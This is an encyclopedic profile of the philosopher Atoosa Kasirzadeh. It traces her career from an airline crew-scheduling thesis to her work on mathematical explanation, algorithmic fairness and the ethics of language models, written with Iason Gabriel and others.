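# Atoosa Kasirzadeh: career and work, from philosophy of science to AI ethics and safety

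## What training, posts and honors has Atoosa Kasirzadeh had?

Atoosa Kasirzadeh is a philosopher and AI researcher who works as an assistant professor at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh. She earned her first doctorate in Montréal in 2015, in operations research, which uses mathematical models and algorithms to plan large operations, such as assigning crews to flights. Her second, from Toronto in 2021, is in the philosophy of science, the study of how scientists explain and model phenomena and justify their claims. Much of her later work is on value alignment, which means making AI systems act in accordance with human values and includes deciding which values and whose.

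In a 2025 interview for Carnegie Mellon University's *Faculty Spotlight*, she said her current research was on value alignment and risk governance. She uses "risk governance" to mean the policies and organizational structures people use to identify, measure and reduce the risks of AI, and she looks for models in older fields such as aviation safety. The public record of her career consists mostly of short profiles written by her or her employers, which agree on the outline but differ on a few dates and titles.

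### Engineering, mathematics and the Montréal thesis

Kasirzadeh studied engineering and mathematics in Iran, Sweden and Switzerland, according to her 2021 Australian National University profile. Her website lists a bachelor's and a master's degree in systems engineering. She then pursued a doctorate at the École Polytechnique de Montréal and GERAD, a Montréal research group in decision analysis, under François Soumis and Mohammed Saddoune.

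Kasirzadeh's thesis, *Optimisation intégrée des rotations et des blocs mensuels personnalisés des équipages* (July 2015), is about giving each of an airline's pilots and copilots a schedule for the coming month. Crews are an airline's largest expense after fuel, so small improvements save money. The software company Kronos helped fund the work, and its division AD OPT supplied flight data and optimization software.

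Airlines usually schedule crews in two steps. In the first step, crew pairing, they group flights into "pairings". A pairing is a run of working days and overnight stops that starts and ends at the same home airport, and on short and medium routes it lasts one to five days. The planner looks for the cheapest set of pairings that covers all the flights, without yet assigning people to them. In the second step, crew assignment, the planner combines pairings with rest days and vacations into monthly schedules for particular people.

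The split makes the problem small enough to solve, but it can miss the best overall schedule because the first step ignores the limits of the second. Suppose the cheapest way to cover eight flights is a single four-day pairing, but every available pilot has a vacation or compulsory rest during those four days. Two shorter pairings would have cost slightly more and fitted easily, but the pairings are already fixed by the time the conflict appears.

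Other researchers had already merged the two steps for anonymous schedules, which airlines draw up without names and crew members then choose in order of seniority. Such schedules had long been the usual practice in North America. Kasirzadeh worked on personalized schedules, which are more common in Europe and take each person's wishes into account from the start. A pilot and a copilot who want different vacations will get different monthly schedules. If they also fly different pairings, one late aircraft disrupts two sets of onward flights instead of one, so the airline wants them to share pairings even when their schedules differ.

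Her method, described in the thesis's fifth chapter, alternates between scheduling pilots and copilots. The program starts from an existing set of pairings and builds schedules for the pilots, changing the pairings where that helps. It then uses the new pairings to solve the copilots' problem, returns the result to the pilots' problem, and stops after a fixed number of rounds (three in the reported tests). She considered rewarding the program for each shared pairing, but restricted its search instead because that took less computing time. An earlier version of the chapter appeared as a GERAD report, *Simultaneous optimization of personalized integrated scheduling for pilots and copilots* (2014), written with Soumis, Saddoune and Mehdi Towhidi.

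Within each round the mathematics is a set partitioning problem: divide the flights among the schedules so that each flight belongs to exactly one. In slightly simplified notation, let $x_{ls}$ equal 1 if pilot $l$ receives schedule $s$ and 0 otherwise, let $C_{ls}$ be the cost of that schedule, and let $u_f$ equal 1 if flight $f$ ends up without a pilot. The program minimizes

$$\sum_{l}\sum_{s} C_{ls}\,x_{ls} \;+\; 10{,}000\sum_{f} u_f$$

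on two conditions. Every flight must appear in exactly one chosen schedule or else count as uncovered, and no pilot may receive more than one schedule. The cost $C_{ls}$ is the cost of the pairings in the schedule, plus a penalty for each vacation request it refuses, minus a bonus for each flight the pilot had asked for. In the comparison with the two-step method, Kasirzadeh set the penalty at 5,000 and the bonus at 50. So an uncovered flight counted twice as much as a refused vacation, and a refused vacation a hundred times as much as a missed preferred flight. She chose these weights after preliminary tests, looking for values that satisfied many requests while leaving few flights without a crew.

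Even a modest airline has far too many possible monthly schedules to list, so the program uses column generation. It solves the problem with a few schedules, then searches, one crew member at a time, for a new schedule that would lower the total cost. In principle the search ends when no such schedule exists, but Kasirzadeh ended it earlier, once 25 iterations had improved the result by less than 0.01%. Her method is therefore a heuristic. It takes into account what the two-step approach leaves out, but it does not guarantee the best possible schedule either.

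She tested it on three monthly timetables from a large airline, each with 1,013 to 1,854 flights, 33 to 47 pilots and an equal number of copilots. Compared with the two-step method, it raised the share of vacation requests satisfied by 5.25% for pilots and 4.14% for copilots. The average gain on preferred flights was under 3%. Pilots and copilots still shared more than 97% of their pairings in every test.

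These are modest gains on small cases. Kasirzadeh had no real crew preferences, so she generated them at random, using patterns that industry analysts considered typical. In a preliminary run with 5,613 flights and 145 pilots, a single round took more than a day. Of the thesis's other two articles, one reviews the field and solves only the assignment step, for up to 305 pilots. She put its data sets online because researchers in the area seldom tested their methods on the same data. The other article deals with repairing the schedules of pilots and copilots together, within a window of a few days, when weather or a breakdown disrupts the plan on the day of operation.

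### From scheduling to philosophy

Ten years later, in the interview for Carnegie Mellon University, Kasirzadeh traced her move into philosophy to this work. She recalled using "Air Canada datasets" to design personalized schedules for pilots and copilots, working at AI companies, and consulting for governments and firms. She said she saw first-hand in these jobs how computational systems influence organizations and social life. During the doctorate she became increasingly interested in the wider effects of such tools, "especially the values we embed in their design and deployment". Philosophy of science attracted her because it already had many scientists, engineers and mathematicians who studied how technical systems relate to human concerns.

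In the thesis, she does not name the airline whose flight data she used. She calls it a major North American airline in one place and a major US carrier in another, so the Air Canada data may belong to other work from the same years.

An account given a decade later can make a path look straighter than it was, but the acknowledgements in her thesis, written at the time, give this one some support. She thanks the psychiatrist Viktor Frankl for introducing her to the importance of "non-mathematical optimization", and says his book encouraged her to look for a conceptual link between that and the mathematical kind. The remark is light, but it shows that she had interests outside engineering.

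The list of talks on her website shows how quickly the change came. In August 2015 she presented the pilot and copilot rescheduling problem at a scheduling conference in Prague. In April 2016 she spoke in Dubrovnik on the explanatory role of mathematics in the social sciences, using health economics as her case. For the next three years nearly all her talks were on mathematics, simulation and explanation. Artificial intelligence became a regular subject only in the autumn of 2019, when she gave a talk on "mathematical and causal faces of explainable AI" at four American philosophy departments. This suggests that in 2016 she moved first into the philosophy of mathematics and explanation, and that the ethics of automated systems, which she stresses in the interview, became the main subject of her public work later.

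Her second doctorate, in the philosophy of science and technology, is from the University of Toronto; PhilPeople, an online directory of philosophers, dates it to 2021. While there, she assisted in courses on subjects including bioethics, probability and the history of physics, and in 2019 she taught her own course on the philosophy and history of technology. She also co-taught a seminar on the ethics of AI in 2018 for the University of Munich and Venice International University.

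### Posts

Kasirzadeh took up her first research post before she had finished at Toronto, and several of her later appointments overlapped.

| Dates | Institution | Post |
|---|---|---|
| About 2020 to 2021 | Australian National University | Postdoctoral research fellow |
| Summer to fall 2021 | DeepMind, London | Visiting research scientist |
| January 2022 to June 2024 | University of Edinburgh | Chancellor's Fellow; Research Lead at the Centre for Technomoral Futures |
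| 2023 | UK government and UK Research and Innovation | Senior policy fellow |
| Active in 2023 | Alan Turing Institute | Group research lead |
| Before 2025 | University of Oxford | Governance of AI Fellow |
| 2024 onwards | Carnegie Mellon University | Assistant professor |
| Between 2024 and 2025 | Google Research | Visiting faculty |
| Current in January 2026 | Google DeepMind | Research scientist, part-time |
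| Current in August 2026 | Centre for the Governance of AI | Research affiliate |

At the Australian National University, she was a member of Humanizing Machine Intelligence, a project on the ethics of automated systems, and taught courses on the social implications of AI. She spent the summer and fall of 2021 working on the ethics of AI at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London. She had accepted her next job, at Edinburgh, that March.

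Kasirzadeh was a Chancellor's Fellow, or tenure-track assistant professor, at the University of Edinburgh, in a joint position between the philosophy department and the Edinburgh Futures Institute. She also led research at the Centre for Technomoral Futures, which studies the ethics of new technology. According to the Centre's profile of her, she studied how people use mathematical and computational tools to understand the world, how those tools change thinking and life in turn, and how people can steer them towards a more just world. She taught a course on the ethics and politics of data with the philosopher Shannon Vallor in 2022, and one on algorithmic fairness in 2024. Her paper on language models with Iason Gabriel of DeepMind also came out in these years.

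While at Edinburgh, Kasirzadeh also worked at the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI. She was a group research lead there, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's profile of her. Her best-documented work in that post is a 2023 workshop series, "New Perspectives on AI Futures", which Edinburgh and the Turing Institute ran together with her as principal investigator. She also signed the statement on AI risk from the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, which listed her with both affiliations.

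In the same year she held a senior policy fellowship from Britain's Department for Culture, Media and Sport and the national research funder, UK Research and Innovation. Her subject was how to govern generative AI, systems that produce text, images and other content. ChatGPT had appeared in November 2022, and governments were just starting to respond. The ethics consultancy Principia also listed her as a specialist advisor in a profile from her time in Edinburgh.

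Kasirzadeh joined Carnegie Mellon about two months after leaving Edinburgh. *Dietrich College Welcomes New Faculty in 2024* (Kish, 2024), dated August 19, lists her among 28 new academics. Her main post is in the Department of Philosophy. Her own biography lists joint affiliations in philosophy and in Software and Societal Systems, a department that studies software together with its social setting, but the university describes the second as a courtesy appointment. That term usually means that a professor has ties to a department but is not employed there. She is also a core member of Carnegie Mellon's Institute for Complex Social Dynamics.

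Tech Policy Press' profile describes her as both an assistant professor at Carnegie Mellon and a visiting faculty researcher at Google, so her Google Research visit overlapped with her first period in Pittsburgh. By January 2026 she listed that visit among her past posts and a part-time position as research scientist at Google DeepMind among her current ones. She had also been a visitor at DeepMind in 2021. One of the companies that her work on AI governance concerns therefore pays her for part of her time, a connection she states openly in her biographies.

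As of late 2026, the most recent evidence of her posts is from August, when her profile at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a nonprofit research organization, still listed her as an affiliate and as an assistant professor at Carnegie Mellon. Nothing indicates that she has since left either place, or DeepMind.

### Honors

In December 2020, while still a doctoral student, Kasirzadeh appeared on the list of 100 Brilliant Women in AI Ethics for 2021. She was an honoree of the Mayfield | Divot AI List in 2025.

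The more substantial award, because it funds research, is an AI2050 Early Career Fellowship from Schmidt Sciences, the philanthropic organization of Eric and Wendy Schmidt. The fellows work on a set list of "hard problems", and hers is alignment. According to her Schmidt Sciences profile, the project is about how people can make sure AI systems' goals and values match their own. It combines philosophy, systems theory, game theory and practical work with AI, while other approaches focus mainly on technical analysis. She studies language models, which learn from text how to continue it and so can converse and write, and related models that also handle other media.

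Sources date this fellowship differently. Her Schmidt Sciences profile is headed "2023 Early Career Fellow", but the biography below it calls her a 2024 fellow, and her website gives the term as 2024 to 2026. The organization probably uses the year of the selection round, while she uses the year the fellowship began. The better dates for the work itself are 2024 to 2026.

### Service

Kasirzadeh has done much of her service for conferences where computer scientists meet people from law, philosophy and the social sciences. Her longest connection is with FAccT, the Association for Computing Machinery's conference on fairness, accountability and transparency. She co-chaired its program in 2023, helped run a tutorial on "sociotechnical AI safety" there in 2024, and later joined the steering committee. She also co-chaired the program for the 2025 and 2026 conferences of the International Association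 for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI).

These roles place her in two communities that have often disagreed. FAccT formed around concern about harms that automated systems already cause, such as discrimination in lending or hiring, while many AI safety researchers worry mainly about what more powerful systems might do later. IASEAI's name includes both concerns, and Kasirzadeh addresses both in her writing on AI risk.

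She is a member of the World Economic Forum's Global Future Council on Artificial General Intelligence for 2025 to 2027. The council advises on AI that could match people across most kinds of intellectual work. In 2022 and 2023 she was lead guest editor of a collection on "Philosophy of Science in Light of AI" for the philosophy journal *Synthese*. She also co-organized a symposium on data science at the Philosophy of Science Association's meeting in November 2022.

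## What did she argue about explanation, in mathematics and in machine learning?

Many explanations in science name a cause. Scientists also explain things with mathematics, but numbers don't cause anything, so philosophers disagree about how these explanations work. This was the main subject of Kasirzadeh's doctoral work at Toronto. *A New Role for Mathematics in Empirical Sciences* (Kasirzadeh, 2020) starts from the two roles that philosophers usually give mathematics. One is to represent a phenomenon, as a map represents a town. The other is to constrain it. For example, a mother cannot divide 23 whole strawberries equally among three children because 23 is not divisible by three.

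Kasirzadeh adds a third, the "bridging" role. Scientists sometimes have two very different but successful mathematical descriptions of one phenomenon and cannot see how they are related. Mathematics that belongs to neither description may then explain the connection.

### The lizard's skin

Her main example is the ocellated lizard of southern Europe. It is born brown with white spots, and within months its scales form a green and black pattern. Individual scales then switch between the two colors until the animal matures. Manukyan and colleagues reported in 2017 that a scale's switching depends on its six or so neighbors. Green scales tend to end up with four black neighbors and two green ones, and black scales with three of each. The skin therefore behaves like a cellular automaton, a grid of units that change state step by step according to rules about the units next to them.

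Biologists already had another theory of skin patterns. In 1952 Alan Turing showed that two interacting substances which spread at different speeds can turn a uniform surface into a patterned one. Later researchers applied his idea to pigment cells. For one kind of cell, with density $u$, the equation is

$$\frac{\partial u}{\partial t}=F(u,v,w)-c_u u+D_u\nabla^2 u$$

Here $v$ is the density of a second kind of cell, and $w$ is a factor that acts over longer distances. The term $F$ describes the interactions among the three, $c_u u$ the loss of cells, and $D_u\nabla^2 u$ their spread through the skin. The equation describes smooth changes among cells only about 0.02 millimeters across, so it is not obvious why an adult's scale, which is about a millimeter wide, should flip color as a whole.

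The link came from geometry. Mark the center of every scale with a point. A Voronoi diagram divides the surface into regions, each containing all the places nearest to one of the points, and the result looks much like lizard skin. A Delaunay triangulation joins the points whose regions touch. The two are "dual", meaning that each border in the first corresponds to a connecting line in the second. Manukyan's team could therefore start with Turing's equations on scale-shaped regions and move to equations on the network of centers, where the spreading term becomes a sum over neighbors:

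$$\nabla^2 U(z)=\sum_{z'}\,[\,U(z')-U(z)\,]$$

$U(z)$ is the average density in the scale centered at $z$, and the $z'$ are the centers of the scales around it. Each scale now counts as one unit that responds to its neighbors. In simulations, the network behaved statistically like the cellular automaton once the team cut the spread of cells between scales by more than 80%. The cut has a physical basis, because skin thickness differs greatly between the scales and the gaps.

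Kasirzadeh uses the case to argue against the "inferential account" of Otávio Bueno, Mark Colyvan and Steven French, which holds that scientists translate a phenomenon into mathematics, derive consequences, and translate those back. She says no one could have derived the automaton from Turing's equations alone. The team needed the duality, which its mathematician Stanislav Smirnov contributed, and then had to use an approximation instead of a strict derivation.

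How new this role is depends on how narrowly one reads "derive". Mathematicians routinely use outside theorems to draw consequences, so Bueno and his colleagues could treat the duality as one more premise. Her point about approximation seems harder for them to accommodate, because the last step depends on simulations and on knowing in advance which automaton the equations should match.

Her other case comes from quantum mechanics, which physicists formulated in the 1920s both with matrices and with waves. The two versions gave the same numerical results. Schrödinger tried to prove them equivalent but did not fully succeed. John von Neumann later proved their equivalence using the Riesz–Fischer theorem, a result from a different branch of mathematics. Neither version is a consequence of the other, so "derivation" is a poor word for what he achieved.

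### If 13 were not prime

Kasirzadeh (2021), in *Counter Countermathematical Explanations*, criticizes a rival account of how mathematics explains. A counterfactual is a claim about what would have happened had some fact been different. On the counterfactual theory of explanation, C explains E if both are true and E would not have been true without C. For example, Suzy's throwing a rock explains why the window broke, because it would not have broken if she had not thrown the rock.

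Baron, Colyvan and Ripley extended this theory to mathematics in papers of 2017 and 2020. Reutlinger, Colyvan and Krzyżanowska defended a similar extension in *The Prospects for a Monist Theory of Non-causal Explanation* (2020). Extending the theory is attractive because a single theory would then cover both causal and mathematical explanations.

Their standard example is a North American cicada that emerges every 13 years. Ecological conditions limit its life cycle to between 12 and 18 years, and its predators are assumed to have cycles too. A cicada with a 12-year cycle would meet a 3-year predator every time it emerged, while one with a 13-year cycle would meet it only every 39 years. A prime-numbered cycle keeps such meetings rare. Baron and colleagues conclude that the primeness of 13 helps explain the cycle, because if 13 were not prime, the cicadas would not have 13-year cycles. Philosophers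 call such a statement a countermathematical, a counterfactual that supposes a mathematical truth to be false.

To judge whether the claim is true, Baron and colleagues change as little mathematics as they can. They replace multiplication with an operation, ×\*, that gives 13 when applied to 2 and 6 and otherwise works like multiplication. They keep the correspondence between numbers and years. A 13-year cicada would then meet 2-year and 6-year predators whenever it emerged, and evolution would have favored some other cycle.

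Kasirzadeh's first objection is that the small change leads to a contradiction. With brackets added, her calculation is

$$2\times^{*}(2\times^{*}3)=2\times^{*}6=13$$

$$(2\times^{*}2)\times^{*}3=4\times^{*}3=12$$

She writes both left-hand sides without brackets, as 2 ×\* 2 ×\* 3, so that one expression equals both 12 and 13. She considers three ways Baron and colleagues could avoid this contradiction. They could forbid the substitution of equals for equals, remove 12 from the numbers, or change 2 × 2 or 2 × 3 as well. She argues that each would turn their "surgical strike" into "a doomsday attack on number theory", doing far more damage than they intended.

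However, by leaving out the brackets, she assumes that ×\* is associative, meaning that the grouping of the factors makes no difference. (She also assumes that 3 ×\* 4 equals 4 ×\* 3, which the defenders can grant.) If they give up associativity, the two lines evaluate different expressions and the contradiction disappears, so a multiplication table with one altered entry is odd but consistent.

This defence still has problems. Under ×\*, 2 divides 4 and 4 divides 12, but 2 no longer divides 12, since no number gives 12 when combined with 2. Multiplication also stops being repeated addition, because six twos still add up to 12. This is a serious problem for the cicada explanation. The years when a 2-year predator appears are found by repeated addition (2, 4, 6 and so on), so it appears in years 12 and 14 and misses the cicadas in year 13, even if 2 counts as a "factor" of 13. Baron and colleagues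 could change addition too, but then the change is no longer small. So the first objection doesn't prove a contradiction, but much of it still holds as a complaint that no small change is enough.

She also considers logics that tolerate some contradictions. She replies that such a logic might not tolerate "13 is prime and not prime", and that the defenders would have to show that this contradiction is harmless.

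Her second objection concerns how the supposed change affects the rest of the world. Baron and colleagues say that if 13 had the factors 19 and 23, the cicadas would keep their cycle, because ecological conditions rule out predators with such long cycles. Kasirzadeh replies that if 23 divides 13, the ecological limits might have shifted as well, and the theory has no rule for deciding whether they would. If 13 were instead divisible only by 1, and not by itself, it would not be prime, but the cicadas would avoid predators at least as well as before. Whether primeness "makes a difference" therefore depends on which impossible change one picks.

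In pure mathematics she finds the opposite problem, that there is too little to trace. Baron and colleagues explain why the product of three consecutive numbers, such as 503, 504 and 505, is always divisible by 6. Part of their explanation is that at least one of the three is even. If none were even, it would follow immediately that the product is odd. Kasirzadeh thinks this step is too immediate to show how one fact depends on another.

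Finally, she argues that countermathematicals bring no explanatory benefit. People use ordinary counterfactuals to predict and control events, and nobody can do that with the supposition that 13 is not prime. She also suspects that Baron and colleagues chose their impossible world because it gave the answer they already wanted. Ordinary counterfactuals have a similar problem, which weakens this last charge. Many philosophers judge them by the possible worlds most similar to ours. "If Nixon had pressed the button, there would have been a nuclear holocaust" seems true, yet a world with a holocaust is very different from ours. Kasirzadeh herself used this example in another paper the same year.

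Her own proposal for the cicadas is to vary only the empirical facts and treat mathematics as a fixed constraint. If ecological conditions had limited the cycle to 14 to 16 years, the cicadas would not have 13-year cycles. That is true, but it shows the importance of the limits, not of primeness. To account for primeness, she falls back on mathematics' role as a constraint. She leaves open the question of explanation within pure mathematics.

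Halpern (2025), in *Explanations of Mathematical Statements*, defines such explanations using impossible worlds, so the general approach Kasirzadeh criticized is still in use. Kuorikoski, in a talk at Stockholm University before Kasirzadeh's paper, went further than she does, arguing that if explaining means tracking what objectively depends on what, there are no mathematical explanations at all.

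### If Nora had not been Latina

Computer scientists also rely on counterfactuals to test whether an algorithm is fair and to explain its decisions. In *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021), Kasirzadeh and Andrew Smart, a researcher at Google, ask what a fairness test requires when the counterfactual changes someone's race.

Their main target is "counterfactual fairness", which Kusner and colleagues proposed in 2017. On this definition a prediction about a person is fair if it would have been the same had the person belonged to another demographic group. Formally,

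$$P(\hat Y_{A\leftarrow a}(U)=y\mid X=x,A=a)=P(\hat Y_{A\leftarrow a'}(U)=y\mid X=x,A=a)$$

Here $\hat Y$ is the prediction, $A$ the protected attribute, $X$ the other facts about the person, and $U$ the background factors the model takes as given. The arrow means "set to". (Kasirzadeh and Smart print $A=a'$ at the end of the formula, which is evidently a slip because both sides concern the same actual person.) In Kusner and colleagues' example, a law school uses race, sex, college grades and an entrance exam to predict applicants' first-year grades.

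Suppose the school rejects Nora, who is Latina. The test requires its designers to imagine Nora with a different race, and what that means depends on what race is. Kasirzadeh and Smart distinguish three views:

- On the biological view, race is a set of inherited physical traits. A designer could imagine swapping those, but scientists and philosophers have largely discredited the view.
- Racial skeptics hold that races do not exist, which leaves nothing to change.
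- Social constructivists hold that history and power created races, and that the concept remains useful for fighting injustice. On this view a designer cannot easily change Nora's race and leave the rest of her life alone.

So the test seems to fit only the theory of race that its users would be least willing to defend.

The test's formula keeps only the background factors $U$ fixed, so if race affects grades in the model, Nora's grades may change too. Kasirzadeh and Smart therefore overstate what the test holds fixed when they describe it as keeping everything about the person the same except race. They come closer to the real difficulty when they ask how designers could know which facts about a person depend on race.

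Kusner and colleagues had already argued in their own paper that researchers can experiment on the *perception* of race, and this is a strong reply. An investigator can send employers identical applications under different names and learn whether the name matters, without any theory of what race is. Kasirzadeh and Smart answer that people do not agree on how to perceive race either, so the designers still have to say what they are varying. This answer is weak against the job-application experiment, because the investigator can report the effect of the names. It works better for the law school, because grades and exam scores reflect years of schooling, which a change in how one reader perceives Nora on one day does not capture.

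The two do not call for a ban, and they note that doctors sometimes use race or sex to decide whom to screen for a disease. They list questions for designers to answer first, including which view of race they have adopted, whom they consulted, and what they lose by turning race into a variable. In *Beyond Model Interpretability*, Smart and Kasirzadeh (2024) add that in some morally important areas, people need a "socio-structural" explanation, which draws on the society around the model, as well as a description of the model's inner workings or of how its inputs relate to its outputs.

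### Advice that misleads

In *Explanation Hacking* (2024), Kasirzadeh and the philosopher Emily Sullivan argue that even clear, actionable advice about how to get a different decision from an automated system has ethical drawbacks. Computer scientists call giving such advice algorithmic recourse. For example, a lender might tell Nora that she would have received a loan with an income of $60,000 instead of $40,000. Income looks like a safer subject for counterfactuals than race, because the claim is clear and Nora can act on it.

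A decision usually has many true counterfactual explanations, and someone has to choose among them. Suppose a model rejects an applicant mostly because of her age and partly because of her debts. She cannot change her age, so a lender that gives only actionable advice will tell her to pay off the debts. The advice may be accurate, but it misleads her about why she was rejected, and she may never learn that she has grounds to complain about age discrimination. The advice also holds only if nothing else changes. If she needs three years to clear the debts, she will be three years older when she applies again, and the lender may have a new model by then.

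Sullivan and Kasirzadeh compare the problem to p-hacking, in which researchers try one analysis after another until a result looks statistically significant. A company with many explanations to choose from can likewise pick one that suits it. They recommend making understanding the aim of explanations instead.

A rejected applicant may care more about getting the loan than about understanding the model, which is a difficulty for the argument. But a lender can give her both the main reasons for the decision and recourse, meaning a realistic way to change it. The argument is much stronger against offering recourse instead of reasons than against offering both.

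### Problems that better code cannot fix

A lender might explain its decisions perfectly and still run a harmful business. *The Ethical Gravity Thesis* (Kasirzadeh and Klein, 2021) begins with a programmer whose employer makes high-interest payday loans. The program must find people who will never quite repay their loans but will not go bankrupt. Even if the programmer removes data on race and meets every technical standard of fairness, the product will still exploit its customers.

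Kasirzadeh and Colin Klein, a colleague at the Australian National University, generalize from this case using the work of the neuroscientist David Marr, who studied vision at several levels of analysis. Many accounts of Marr list three levels, but Kasirzadeh and Klein count four because they include the overall goal, which others treat as only a starting point.

| Level | What it covers | In the payday-loan case |
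|---|---|---|
| Functional | The overall goal | Profit from people who stay in debt |
| Computational | The mathematical task | Predict the interest each applicant will pay |
| Algorithmic | The procedure for solving it | A particular learning algorithm |
| Implementational | Programs, data and auditing | Past customers' records |

Kasirzadeh and Klein argue that an ethical problem at one level will normally persist at every level below it, though lower levels can also add new problems. They reason that if a lower level faithfully does what the higher level requires, it will have the same harmful effects. If it does not, perhaps because a programmer quietly sabotages the product, code reviews, managers and market pressure will tend to correct the "error".

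The first argument is close to true by definition, so the thesis depends mostly on the second. That argument is a claim about how institutions behave, which Kasirzadeh and her co-author support with examples rather than measurements. Their arguments support the cautious version of the thesis in the body of the paper, which allows for isolated exceptions, but in the conclusion they write that lower levels "necessarily" inherit the problems.

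In practice, it helps locate problems. Kasirzadeh and Klein discuss an American program for choosing which patients should get extra medical care, which Obermeyer and colleagues studied in 2019. The goal was reasonable, but the designers had the program predict each patient's future costs as a stand-in for medical need. Black patients in the United States receive less care than equally ill white patients, so they cost less and the program underestimated their needs. Only 18% of the patients it selected were Black, compared with about 47% if the program had been unbiased. The problem was at the computational level, so a better algorithm for predicting costs would have kept the bias, but the designers could fix it by having the program predict something other than cost.

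## What has she written with Iason Gabriel and others about language models and AI agents?

Kasirzadeh wrote her main papers on chatbots and AI agents with Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at Google DeepMind. He leads the company's Humanity, Ethics and Alignment Research Team, according to a speaker page from the Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI. Before that he taught moral and political philosophy at Oxford and worked for the United Nations. Both contributed to a 2022 catalog of harms that language models might cause. The two then wrote their own paper on what a chatbot should aim for besides avoiding harm, and in 2025 they wrote about AI agents, which act as well as talk.

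### A catalog of risks

*Taxonomy of Risks posed by Language Models* (2022) describes 21 risks in six areas. Laura Weidinger of DeepMind led the group of 23 authors, and Kasirzadeh is listed tenth. The group held workshops among DeepMind researchers to collect possible harms, then searched academic papers, policy reports and news articles for any they had missed.

They call a risk "observed" if there was already evidence of it in language models, and "anticipated" if nobody had yet seen it in them but it seemed likely enough to deserve attention. Most areas contain both kinds.

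| Area | One of its risks | Status in 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination, hate speech and exclusion | A model defines "family" in a way that leaves many families out | Observed |
| Information hazards | A model reveals private details from its training text | Observed |
| Misinformation harms | A model gives a wrong dose for a medicine | Observed |
| Malicious uses | Criminals use a model to write personalized scams | Anticipated |
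| Human-computer interaction harms | People rely too much on a chatbot because it seems human | Anticipated |
| Environmental and socioeconomic harms | Customer-service jobs disappear or get worse | Anticipated |

The privacy risk had already been observed in GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, which gave out people's phone numbers and email addresses without any malicious prompting because its training text included web pages that listed them. Fraud was still an anticipated risk. The group thought that a criminal might train a model on someone's past messages and use it to impersonate that person. They expected many anticipated risks to become observed ones, so the labels reflect only what people knew in 2022.

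*Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (2021) was a forerunner of the six-part scheme. *The AI risk repository* (2024), a database that combines many earlier lists of AI risks, used the 2022 taxonomy as its starting framework, partly because the taxonomy and its related papers were among the most cited.

### What makes a conversation good

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2022), in *In conversation with Artificial Intelligence*, argue that removing harms one at a time does not settle what good speech would be. A chatbot could avoid all 21 risks and still help no one. They wrote much of the paper while Kasirzadeh was at DeepMind, and the journal *Philosophy & Technology* published the final version in 2023.

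They start from pragmatics, the study of how context shapes what people mean. In one of their examples, a person feels bad about the political situation in the Middle East and asks a chatbot what to do. The chatbot suggests doing "whatever makes you feel better". Taken literally, the advice would allow bullying one's colleagues. Hardly anyone would read it that way, but only because the context rules it out.

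Philosophers in this tradition also sort utterances by what the speaker is doing with them, and Kasirzadeh and Gabriel consider five kinds. A statement of fact, such as "It's raining", is good if it is true. Advice is good if following it would get listeners something they have reason to want. The other three kinds fit a chatbot less well. An expression of feeling, such as "I'm so angry right now", seems to presuppose a mind. A declaration of war works only if the speaker has the authority to declare one. A promise from a system that cannot remember or keep it is worth little.

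They conclude that no single test of truth fits everything a chatbot outputs, and that chatbots should mostly avoid the three awkward kinds. They allow exceptions, such as a therapy chatbot that says "I'm sorry to hear that", if this helps the patient and the patient knows what kind of system it is. The point about promises depends on the technology of 2022, since an assistant with lasting memory and calendar access can keep a promise to send a reminder.

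For conversation as a whole they turn to Paul Grice, a philosopher who treated talk as a form of cooperation. On his view, people should contribute what the accepted purpose of the exchange requires. He spelled this out in four maxims:

- **Quantity:** give as much information as the purpose needs, and not much more.
- **Quality:** do not say what you believe to be false or lack evidence for.
- **Relation:** keep to what is relevant.
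- **Manner:** be clear, and avoid ambiguity and needless length.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel think a good chatbot should follow all four maxims, but they doubt that anyone could design one from them alone. How much information is enough, and what counts as adequate evidence, depend on the purpose of the conversation. So they add "discursive ideals", norms for a particular kind of conversation, and sketch them for science, democratic debate and creative work.

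Scientists use language to explain, predict and control things, so they value accuracy, consistency and simplicity. These values can conflict, as when a complicated curve fits the data better than a straight line but is harder to understand. Scientists also make value judgments. For example, how much evidence they demand before calling a chemical toxic depends partly on how bad each possible mistake would be. A scientific chatbot should be able to make such judgments explicit.

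*In conversation with AI* (2022), a short summary of the paper, gives an example of the care Kasirzadeh and Gabriel expect of chatbots. A chatbot should check the facts before stating that Proxima Centauri, 4.246 light years away, is the closest star to Earth. Strictly speaking, the closest star is the Sun. Most readers will assume the Sun is excluded, so the example also shows, probably by accident, how much even a plain factual statement depends on context.

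The aim of democratic debate is cooperation between people who disagree. Its main ideal is civility, which means showing others respect, tolerance and consideration. People in such debates talk about their own needs and identities as well as about facts, so sincerity matters alongside accuracy. In creative work the aim is originality, and truth matters much less. A chatbot playing a character can express anger or make promises. Some limits remain, and the authors cite *AI Dungeon*, a text adventure game that sometimes generated sexual stories involving children.

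### One question, two answers

The following example is constructed, because Kasirzadeh and Gabriel do not follow a single question through different settings. Suppose an engineer asks a research chatbot, "Is nuclear power safe?" A good answer would compare deaths per unit of electricity for nuclear power and its rivals, give the uncertainty in those figures, and add that "safe" depends on which risks people will accept.

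Now suppose a resident asks the same question in an online town meeting about a proposed plant, and a chatbot is moderating. If the chatbot gave a verdict, even an accurate one, many residents might feel that it had taken sides. It would do better to give the few facts that bear on the local decision, describe each side's concerns fairly, and invite people to explain their reasons. If a resident then says she would be frightened to live near the plant, accident statistics wouldn't correct her, because she is sincerely describing her own feelings.

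Both answers satisfy the maxim of quality, since neither contains a falsehood. They differ in how much they include and what they treat as relevant, but Grice had already tied both to the purpose of the exchange, so the maxims may explain the difference without the ideals. I think the ideal of civility does add something, because a moderator could humiliate someone while being brief, truthful, relevant and clear, and none of the four maxims forbids it.

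### Who chooses the ideals?

A chatbot that adapts to its setting needs to recognize which setting it is in. People bring research questions, political arguments and requests for stories to the same general-purpose chatbot, and many conversations mix them. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel accept that settings can overlap. Political satire, for example, is both creative and political, and satirists may break the rules of civility on purpose. The two also note the concern that users could get around norms of truthfulness by pretending a request is for fiction.

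Part of their answer is that a chatbot can make the context explicit, perhaps by telling the user what standard of evidence it is applying. That would help someone who had not thought about what kind of conversation they were having, but it would do little about someone who lied.

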